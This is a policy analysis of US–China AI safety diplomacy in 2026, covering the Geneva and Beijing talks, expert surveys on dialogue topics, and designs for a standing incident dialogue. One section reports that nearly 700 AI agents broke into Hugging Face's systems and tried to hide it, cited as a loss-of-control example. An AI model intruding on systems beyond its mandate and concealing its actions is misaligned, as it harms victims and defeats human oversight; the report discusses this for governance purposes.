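# Policy proposals for the September 2026 US–China AI safety talks

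## How the September talks came about

The United States and China are the world's two leading AI powers, and each worries about what the other's systems could do. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led their governments' first official talks on AI safety in more than two years. AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether people misuse them or they act in ways nobody intended. Bessent and He met at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase, days before a summit in Washington between President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping. The two sides agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

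Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies keep most of theirs closed, while China is pursuing worldwide adoption of cheaper, open ones, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. That complicates diplomacy, because neither government can recall a model once people have copied it.

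In the weeks before the September talks, analysts published proposals for what the two governments should do. The history of US–China talks on AI safety was short and mostly discouraging.

### Geneva, May 2024

At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that government experts from both countries should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

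Each government then published its own summary. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) described a "candid and constructive" exchange and said the US had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but gave no examples. In its summary, Beijing asked for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and recorded its "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure", in the translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs. The main restrictions were export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced computer chips to China. The meeting ended without decisions, deliverables or a joint statement, which was the expected result according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

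Scott Singer, who co-directs the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks those talks stalled because the two delegations were mismatched. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The lists of participants only partly support this explanation. A diplomatic department did lead the Chinese delegation, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks as another way to support the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. But China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator also sent officials.

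A different Chinese delegation might not have helped much. Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that US officials stressed before the meeting that Washington's policies would not be up for negotiation. The Americans had therefore already refused to discuss the Chinese side's main demand, which left the Chinese little reason to offer anything on safety in return.

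Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, said at the time that the "real verdict" on the talks would be whether they continued, according to SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites ‘Misuse’ of AI by China*. In August 2024 the two governments agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The Biden administration left office without holding it.

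### The nuclear statement and the two-year gap

The one concrete result of this period came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

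The commitment covers only the decision to launch. Both militaries remain free to use AI in the systems that detect an attack or carry orders, and the readout includes no way to check compliance. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed "red lines" instead.

Accounts differ on where the statement came from. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the newsletter AI Safety in China credits the Geneva meeting. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, credits unofficial talks, saying in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level".

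Diplomats call formal meetings between governments Track I. Track II talks bring together experts with no official role, often from think tanks or universities. In Track 1.5 talks, officials join the experts in a private capacity. Governments sometimes use these meetings to test an idea at little risk before raising it in official channels. Shanahan took part in such talks and may therefore rate them highly, but the timing supports the claim. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* recounts that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a centre at Tsinghua University had been holding a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The Geneva talks lasted a day, and neither government's list of participants included its defence ministry.

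After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration was "relatively lukewarm" about reviving the dialogue, Geopolitechs writes, and the two governments focused on chips and export controls. They held no formal discussion of AI risk between May 2024 and September 2026. Unofficial contact continued. The consultancy Concordia AI counts twelve Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

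### The Beijing agreement of May 2026

By the spring of 2026, advances in AI had given both governments a reason to try again. Frontier models, including Claude Mythos from the American company Anthropic, had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Singer expected Chinese models to reach similar abilities soon. Singer also pointed to a change in China, where the Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that an Anthropic co-founder described as similar to his company's.

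Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) that the two presidents had discussed AI there and agreed that their governments should open a dialogue on it. Bessent ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit, but the White House's official list of results does not mention AI. That list, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths. Neither government published an agenda, a list of participants or a date.

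The Americans said little about the purpose of the talks, and only in interviews. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, so that non-state actors (terrorists, criminals and others who act without a government's authority) could not get hold of powerful models. Both governments can share that aim, but it is hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which are available to everyone by design. Trump sounded less sure that guardrails were possible. He told Fox News that when two countries are competing, "it does not really work that way too much". Before the visit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of checking the brakes before setting off.

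Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, which would have meant mid-July at the latest. On 22 July Reuters, citing five people familiar with the plans, reported that they would take place in September, probably before Xi's visit to Washington. AsiaOne carried the report as *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026).

### The Hugging Face incident

In July, while officials were preparing for the talks, nearly 700 AI agents running on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little or no supervision, also tried to hide what they had done. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and cybersecurity researchers described the episode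 publicly in late August. Nearly every later proposal cites this accident as an example.

The incident showed in practice what is meant by loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Both the developer and the victim were American. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have had to work out quickly whether the incident was an accident or an attack by the US government. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had warned in May that governments could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. This risk is the usual argument for an incident channel, an agreed line for one government to tell the other about a dangerous AI event.

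### The American agenda, and doubts that anyone would meet

Chen, writing for Reuters on 4 September, gave the first account of what Washington wanted to discuss:

- cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks that AI systems direct;
- a request that AI laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks;
- the prospect of a Chinese model as capable as Mythos at cyberattacks;
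- distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model, and which US officials accuse Chinese companies of doing with American models.

One anonymous source supplied all of this, and Chen's sources cautioned that the agenda was still changing. Bessent's aim from May, keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, does not appear in the report, though nothing suggests he had dropped it.

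The idea that laboratories should police themselves matched American domestic policy. In June Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary security reviews of frontier models before release, but the government had not published the criteria. At a G20 meeting at the start of September, the United States urged other countries to avoid writing rules for AI. China signed the resulting Carolina Principles, which discourage AI-specific regulation. Even so, Singer told Reuters that the Chinese side doubted whether Washington regulated its most advanced models enough. The Hugging Face incident gave some support to those doubts, because a laboratory can't police itself unless it notices what its agents are doing.

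China appeared to want the meeting more than the United States did. Chinese officials regarded the AI talks as a major result for the summit and repeatedly told their American counterparts that the talks mattered, according to three of Chen's sources. China's internet regulator publicly warned of "extreme" risks of losing control of AI, and a blog with ties to state media insisted that any limits apply equally to both countries' models. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track II dialogue on AI, asked Chinese contacts what they thought of the American ideas. Experts and officials also discussed safeguards at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in late August.

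Reuters could not establish where the talks would take place. He Lifeng was the obvious choice to lead the Chinese side because he was Bessent's usual counterpart, but Beijing was also considering Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership who coordinates policy on technology and AI. The choice mattered somewhat because Ding's responsibilities would group AI with science and chips rather than with trade, which He Lifeng handled. A US Treasury spokesperson said only that the two sides "may meet in October", after the summit. In a later version of the same story, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), Reuters reported that a White House official had denied that any AI meeting was planned for mid-September.

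Little more than a week after the denial, on 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that talks would go ahead that weekend. The mood before the talks was poor. Days earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for pacing, or deliberately moderating the speed of frontier development so that safety work can keep up. He wanted China to cooperate in this, but he also wanted to keep advanced chips from it. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement "may be near impossible" and that it would be enough for Trump and Xi to acknowledge the risks to both countries.

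### The proposals

Analysts had to write their advice for a meeting that might not happen and whose agenda was known mainly from one anonymous source. Kimmel published a proposal in ChinaTalk in early September. Bill Bishop in the newsletter Sinocism, Catherine Thorbecke in Bloomberg Opinion, Imran Khalid in Foreign Policy in Focus and a team at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, also wrote in the weeks before the talks. The proposals cover which subjects to discuss, whether to make the dialogue permanent, how much each side should show the other, what rules both should follow, how to handle an emergency and whether to slow development together.

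Several of these ideas were already circulating in May, when Singer and a number of Chinese scholars set out what a dialogue should do. The table lists their advice beside Kimmel's. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel recommends starting with threats from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNe) weapons.

| Author | Outlet | Date (2026) | Central recommendation |
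|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Chenghao, Tsinghua University | Summary in AI Safety in China | 11–12 May | Extend the 2024 nuclear statement to other nuclear powers and add detailed controls |
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | Summary in AI Safety in China | 12 May | Work on narrow shared risks through technical exchanges, exercises and communication about incidents |
| Singer | Emissary (Carnegie Endowment) | 13 May | Compare methods of testing models for extreme risks, and refuse to trade chips for safety promises |
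| Cai Cuihong, Fudan University | Summary in AI Safety in China | 14 May | Exchange safety information on equal terms, keep to high-risk issues and include developing countries |
| Kimmel | ChinaTalk | Early September | Open a working group on CBRNe threats, beginning with low-cost information sharing |

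## Choosing subjects that can survive political tension

Official dialogues between the United States and China have often failed, as Jay Kimmel notes in ChinaTalk. Some ended in a political crisis, as when China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Others produced arrangements that failed under strain, such as a defence hotline that the Chinese military did not answer and a 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft that neither side could enforce. Kimmel expects AI talks to face the same pressures and asks which subjects are most likely to survive them.

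The proposal for a working group on CBRNe threats is based on a small survey of experts that Kimmel ran as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

### The survey and its results

Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and six AI safety experts involved in Track II talks. Kimmel asked them to rate twelve possible subjects for a government dialogue on feasibility and value, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks would lead to meaningful progress, given the many ways such talks fail. Value meant the subject's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

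Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it could work. The former officials rated only two subjects above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already made their 2024 statement. The other was using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software, the freely available code that much of the internet runs on. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every subject and considered the subjects more urgent.

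When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four subjects led:

- the help that today's models, or models available soon, could give to someone making CBRNe weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models, meaning safeguards against their use for dangerous biology;
- risks specific to non-state actors;
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk.

Nuclear weapons come up twice in this list. The CBRNe item covers a model that helps somebody build a weapon, while the last item covers AI's effects on the two states' existing nuclear forces.

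Kimmel would leave nuclear forces for later and start with the other three. Experts can discuss those as technical matters, and the two governments' interests generally align on them.

### Where the list of subjects came from

Kimmel took some of the twelve subjects from news coverage of the planned dialogue and others from an earlier study, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025). That study looked for common ground in documents and did not ask experts for ratings. A May 2025 version, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), used 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including both government policies and companies' governance documents. The researchers coded each document for the risks it raised and the kinds of governance it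 favoured, then compared the two countries' codes for overlap.

Siddiqui and colleagues also considered the state of US–China relations and set aside subjects that were too sensitive or tied to existing disputes. Their first recommendation was that the two governments discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep such capabilities from non-state actors. They thought other subjects belonged elsewhere. For instance, companies and standards bodies could discuss reliability and testing against deliberate attack, and Track II meetings could take up newer ideas. Kimmel's leading subjects are close to those this study had already assigned to governments.

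Siddiqui and colleagues themselves caution that a subject can offer common ground without being valuable. Two governments may agree about something that does little to reduce danger. Kimmel's survey helps because it measures value separately.

It does less to address a second weakness, that two documents can use the same word for different aims. Kimmel gives the example of Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI in his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. An American reader may take this to mean protecting users, but in Chinese policy it can also mean protecting the country's technology industry and its national security against foreign threats. A researcher who codes documents by theme could count the shared wording as agreement. The documents were also more than two years old by the September talks, so they predate both Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face incident.

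### How much weight the ratings can bear

Thirteen respondents is a very small sample. In a group of seven, changing one person's rating by two points moves the average by almost 0.3. Kimmel writes that the former officials' two subjects "eked out" more than 50%, so a single respondent may have decided whether a subject passed that threshold.

Kimmel says the former officials on the panel were all professional contacts from Kimmel's time as a diplomat, and the AI safety experts were either contacts or recommended by others. Colleagues often share an outlook, and people who give their time to Track II talks presumably believe that dialogue can achieve something. The two groups also have little to do with each other. Researchers in Track II dialogues and the professionals who brief Congress on AI work "in largely separate professional worlds", according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research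 as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The AI safety experts know more about the risks, but the officials know more about how Beijing negotiates, so their pessimism about whether official talks can succeed probably deserves more weight.

All seven former officials had worked for the American side, but feasibility depends just as much on what Beijing would accept. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests surveying AI experts in both countries about the risks and the most promising ways to address them. Its authors expect many contradictory answers but hope for some unexpected agreement between the two countries' experts. Such a survey would be a better guide than the former officials' views to which subjects Chinese officials would discuss seriously.

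The figure of 50% is also hard to interpret, because the officials gave scores from 1 to 5 and Kimmel does not explain how these were converted. An average score of 2.8 would be 45% if 1 means no chance and 5 means certainty, but 56% if the score is simply divided by five. The figure might also mean that more than half of the officials gave a high score. It is safer to rely on the ranking, in which the officials rated two subjects above the other ten, than on the percentage.

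Kimmel also gives no formula for combining feasibility and value, and the choice of formula can change the ranking. This table shows how, using invented scores.

| Invented subject | Feasibility | Value | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: important but difficult | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| B: moderate on both | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 12.25 |
| C: slightly below B on both | 3.4 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 11.56 |

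Adding the scores puts A level with B and ahead of C, but multiplying them puts A last. Addition lets a high value make up for low feasibility, while multiplication penalises a low score on either measure. Multiplication makes sense if feasibility is the chance of success and value is the benefit of succeeding, because a subject on which talks are bound to fail brings no benefit, however important it is. The choice of method matters for this survey because the former officials thought most of the subjects, like A, were valuable but unlikely to succeed.

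O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) used a fuller method in a larger survey, *Expert Survey*. They asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, also from 1 to 5, and tied each rating to a definite statement. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. They multiplied the two average ratings because they thought an area must do well on both to deserve priority.

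Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came second in that ranking, with averages of 4.67 for importance and 4.33 for tractability. This gives Kimmel's choice only a little support, because each average came from just three people, and they were judging whether research would make progress, not whether two rival governments can discuss the results.

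### The officials' two subjects and Kimmel's first choice

Kimmel recommends starting with a subject that the former officials did not think likely to succeed. They gave CBRNe threats, biosecurity controls and non-state actors no better than an even chance. These subjects must therefore rank at the top because of their value, the Track II group's optimism, or both. The three overlap heavily, since a terrorist who uses a model to make a biological weapon falls under all of them. Anyone who rates one highly will probably rate the others highly too, so the fact that all three rank at the top is weaker evidence than three separate results would be.

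The history of the 2024 statement suggests that nuclear risk might not be the better place to begin, even though it passed the officials' test and did well in the combined ranking. Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) that one simple sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Beijing was sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between China and Russia.

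The next step would be harder. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, thinks the nuclear decision is "likely a class of one". *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (McGuire) argues that there is no other military capability in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. Kimmel also believes China is racing for nuclear parity and does not want to negotiate limits while it is behind. The officials may have rated nuclear risk as a feasible subject partly because the two countries had already reached agreement on it once. A Treasury secretary and a vice-premier who handles trade were also unlikely to take it further.

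The officials' other subject, fixing open-source software, is attractive because banks, hospitals and governments in both countries run much of the same code, so a published repair protects all of them. (Open-source software is different from open-weight models, which people often also call "open source".) Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help but warns that the work itself requires close cooperation, and there was little sign of that in 2026. Anthropic had shared Mythos with about 150 organisations in 15 countries so that they could strengthen their defences, but none was Chinese (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). The US government restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Washington could still pass repairs to Beijing without sharing the model that found the flaws, but that would be much more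 limited cooperation.

The case for CBRNe threats rests mainly on shared interest, and the evidence for that interest goes beyond the survey. McGuire, who distrusts Beijing's motives, accepts that a biological weapon built by a non-state actor with AI's help could be catastrophic for both countries. China's own AI safety framework, updated in September 2025, warns that AI could make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons easier to develop. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds that otherwise different rules around the world reflect a common view that someone should test a model for a few specific dangers before its release.

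Xiao Qian, whose warning about mistaken attacks came up in the May debate, reached a similar conclusion from Beijing at almost the same time as Kimmel. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) identifies misuse by non-state actors as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, beginning with cyber risks and biological misuse. One Chinese scholar's view can't be taken as the government's position, but it is useful support because it comes from outside Kimmel's circle of former American officials.

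Xiao's list also differs from Kimmel's. Xiao suggests that the least politically sensitive subjects may be the effects of AI on children, jobs and education. Talks on these subjects might survive almost any political tension, but they would do little about the catastrophic risks that count in Kimmel's measure of value. Cyber risks present the opposite problem. Xiao would start with them, MacCarthy and Schonander include them in their short list, and they were prominent in the American agenda that Reuters reported on 4 September, but they are not among Kimmel's four leading subjects. Kimmel does not say why, but each government suspects the other of hacking it, which makes a frank exchange about hacking tools harder than one about terrorists and pathogens.

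Even on pathogens, the two governments may agree about the danger but disagree about the remedy, because nearly all Chinese models are open-weight. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see any pressure to restrict these models as a hidden attempt to hold back Chinese industry. They recommend that the talks cover how to make open models safer, not whether companies should release them. This would keep the subject technical, as Kimmel wants, but leave out one of the most important decisions about non-state actors.

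### From a summit statement to a working group

Kimmel proposes that the two governments build up cooperation in stages:

1. At the summit, Trump and Xi affirm that catastrophic risks from AI require talks and understanding between their countries. Ideally they also point to evidence that their officials have acted on the May agreement.
2. The governments open a working group on one or two narrow subjects, with CBRNe threats as the preferred start.
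3. The group begins with information that costs little to share. Each side describes incidents and risks it has observed and the lessons it drew for managing them.
4. The exchange grows into technical and political cooperation, which could later support more ambitious arrangements.

The first stage, under the motto "first, do no harm", is the minimum Kimmel asks of the summit. It is meant to protect the officials who do the work. An official who talks openly with a rival government takes a political risk at home, and a public statement from the president reduces that risk. Kimmel considers treaties unlikely in the near term and is dismissive of bolder schemes such as Plan A, which envisions a pause in AI training.

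Two leaders can issue a statement without having the staff to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise further steps. Kimmel partly agrees, writing that both capitals are still recruiting experts and working out their positions. This is one reason the article also recommends public consultation before the talks. The summit minimum is therefore easy to meet, and meeting it is little indication of whether a working group will achieve anything.

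The third stage requires information that a country can give to a rival without losing much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several countries, holds that such information exists. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety, and it lists risk evaluations and risk management standards among the areas suitable for cooperation. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), this kind of engagement can make the systems built in each country safer, and it can show each government what precautions the other is taking, which may weaken the fear that drives a race.

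Weapons are an awkward subject for such an exchange because sharing details about the danger can increase it. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warned that Track II talks might spread knowledge of how to build systems with greater offensive capabilities. Suppose American testers find a series of questions that leads a model to give useful help with a pathogen. They could tell their Chinese counterparts that the model failed, how they organised the test and what kind of safeguard fixed the problem, but sharing the questions themselves would be dangerous. A working group would need to agree on what could be shared before its first serious exchange, an issue Kimmel's article does not discuss.

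Kimmel also does not say what should happen before the group moves from sharing information to closer cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander are more cautious. They want regular exchanges between technical experts in government agencies, with no bargaining, and would consider red lines or limits on release only after a gradual process had restored some trust. Without a test of progress, a group could do nothing but exchange information for years, and both governments could still call it a success.

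The choice of subject may also do little to protect a dialogue in a crisis. Climate change is as clear a shared interest as the two countries have, yet Beijing suspended climate talks over Taiwan in 2022. It cut off several dialogues at once, whatever their subjects, to show its anger. A well-chosen subject can keep disputes like the one over export controls in Geneva out of the talks, but it has much less influence over outside events. China Focus instead favors cooperation between researchers, which private foundations can fund and which needs no diplomatic agreement.

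In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia over a personal scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) expected Washington to respond by tightening its chip controls, but thought the AI safety talks planned for the following week would still go ahead. He made this forecast the day after the news, and the scandal was a smaller matter than a crisis over Taiwan. Still, the forecast suggests that by then at least one close observer saw the safety talks and the chip dispute as separable.

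### The objection that talks favour delay

American hawks, who favour a hard line towards China, argue that China has little reason to concede anything in direct talks and often benefits when negotiations drag on, because the status quo continues in the meantime. Kimmel adds that both governments may want to talk without acting, because talks give them something to announce after a difficult summit, make them look responsible and can delay binding rules. Critics also cite distillation, the spread of Chinese open-weight models, and China's slow and inadequate enforcement of earlier promises on trade and cyber theft.

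McGuire made the fullest version of this case shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. He argues that the Chinese government worries far more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with AI models, and so treats safety talks as a way to obtain the technology it needs to catch up. He cites China's complaints in Geneva about export controls as proof. He also thinks that Chinese strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their lead. McGuire concludes that China would accept real limits only if it believed it could not catch up and feared punishment for cheating. He wants the United States to tighten export controls until its lead grows from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four.

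McGuire still accepts a dialogue if it covers only safety and excludes export controls. Such a dialogue could build relationships for serious negotiations later. He and Kimmel therefore disagree mostly about what the United States should do outside the talks.

Kimmel calls the hawks' criticisms "fair points" but denies that they make cooperation hopeless. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic channels that already handle them. The two governments will never agree on censorship, so Washington should develop countermeasures at home and promote American AI abroad. That leaves risks that would harm both countries, and Kimmel thinks cooperating on these is worthwhile even with an untrustworthy partner.

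This is a good answer to the claim that talks are pointless, but it only partly answers the claim about delay. Delay harms the United States if Washington holds back other measures while the talks continue. Kimmel's working group does not require that. American officials could exchange information about biological risks and tighten chip rules on the same day. But China may not agree to keep the two separate. Xiao recommends that governments avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, to preserve a minimum of confidence. Hawks would object to making this concession for the sake of talks, and more meetings would mean more periods of restraint.

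MacCarthy and Schonander offer a stronger reply because their proposal involves no bargaining. Each country would adopt safety measures for its own reasons and tell the other about them, so neither could gain by holding out for a concession. But such a dialogue could never produce the binding limits that McGuire hopes to reach eventually. MacCarthy and Schonander openly accept this, and do not want the talks to aim even for shared norms.

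Some former officials defend talking for its own sake. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On this view, even a slow and unproductive dialogue is worthwhile. But Chu also spoke of learning about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, and Chinese officials who heard that would have good reason to say less. Some American politicians also worry about what China could gain from the talks. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor in May that a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. The Republican James Lankford supported the administration's plan.

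The talks have skeptics in China as well. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, predicted that the September meeting would most likely yield "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", Asia Times reported. Chen thinks China really cares about access to technology and relief from export controls, which Kimmel, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to exclude from the talks. If Beijing shares that view, the narrow agenda that makes talks acceptable in Washington also gives China less reason to put effort into them. The working group would then depend on how much Chinese leaders fear an AI-assisted terrorist attack, and Kimmel's panel of former American officials and AI safety experts could only guess at that.

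## A permanent dialogue and who should sit in it

Kimmel's working group would need regular meetings and officials assigned to attend them. Bill Bishop proposed in Sinocism that the two governments set up a permanent Strategic AI Dialogue. The name recalls the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the annual cabinet-level meeting the Obama administration held with China from 2009 to 2016. The record of that meeting and a few similar ones is the best evidence on whether a permanent AI dialogue would last.

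The difficulty of arranging the September talks is a reason to make the dialogue permanent. Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in May, but during the summer Chinese officials were still trying to learn the agenda, partly to decide whom to send, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. With a fixed calendar and named officials on each side, the two governments would not have to settle these matters again before every meeting.

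Familiarity also helps in an emergency, when an official has to judge quickly whether a message from the other side is honest. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for "a habit of talking" between the two capitals. Before the Geneva meeting, CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) had already described regular, structured contact as both what the two powers most needed and the hardest thing to achieve. In China, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) presented the May summit as more valuable for the long-term dialogue it could begin than for any quick breakthrough.

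### A design for a standing dialogue

In September, IAPS published a design for such a body, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Its main model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), a 1998 arrangement under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Each government would appoint a representative to lead a coordinating group. Under it, subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry would work, some on civilian matters and some on military ones. The governments would build up the dialogue in phases.

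The dialogue would have four jobs:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

Officials would do better to settle the definitions before anything goes wrong. They could argue for weeks, for example, about whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the Hugging Face break-in, which involved only American companies. The routine exchanges and reviews also give people work to do between crises, whereas an emergency line on its own can sit unused for years, until nobody is sure who should answer it.

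Other proposals are similar but looser. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest supplementing their regular expert exchanges with a commitment to get in touch when something urgent happens between meetings. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, proposes a working group to explore pacing.

Godek and Elmgren argue from precedent that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow scope and offers both sides some practical or strategic benefit, but the precedents are less encouraging than their argument suggests.

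### What happened to earlier standing dialogues

The Strategic and Economic Dialogue was fairly durable. It met eight times in eight years, including in Beijing in May 2012, just after the activist Chen Guangcheng had taken refuge in the American embassy there. But its scope was broad, and the part most like a dialogue on AI, a working group on cybersecurity, did badly. The two governments set up the group in 2013 alongside the main meeting. China suspended it the following May, after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. The main dialogue still met two months later as planned.

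After the change of president in 2017, the first Trump administration and Beijing replaced the whole arrangement with four separate dialogues. The economic one met once, that July, and produced no joint statement.

Beijing's reaction to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 is a harder test. Kimmel places it in a series that includes the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American EP-3 surveillance plane with a Chinese jet in 2001, both of which led to major pullbacks. In 2022 the Chinese foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. One cancelled the meetings under the MMCA, the agreement on which Godek and Elmgren base their design. Another cancelled the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, which they want to adapt for military AI in the physical world. They would also adapt the Defense Telephone Link, but the Chinese military declined the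 American defence secretary's call on that line in 2023, about six months after the cancellations.

The MMCA can still serve as a model. Its meetings resumed in April 2024 under the same agreement and with the same purpose, so nobody had to negotiate a new forum. The Geneva dialogue on AI had no such framework, and its second round never took place. The comparison is imperfect, because the Biden administration was in office both when the MMCA meetings stopped and when they resumed, while the AI talks had to continue across a change of president. Still, the realistic benefit of a permanent dialogue is that officials can restart it easily. Nothing in this history suggests that Beijing would keep it going during a serious crisis over Taiwan.

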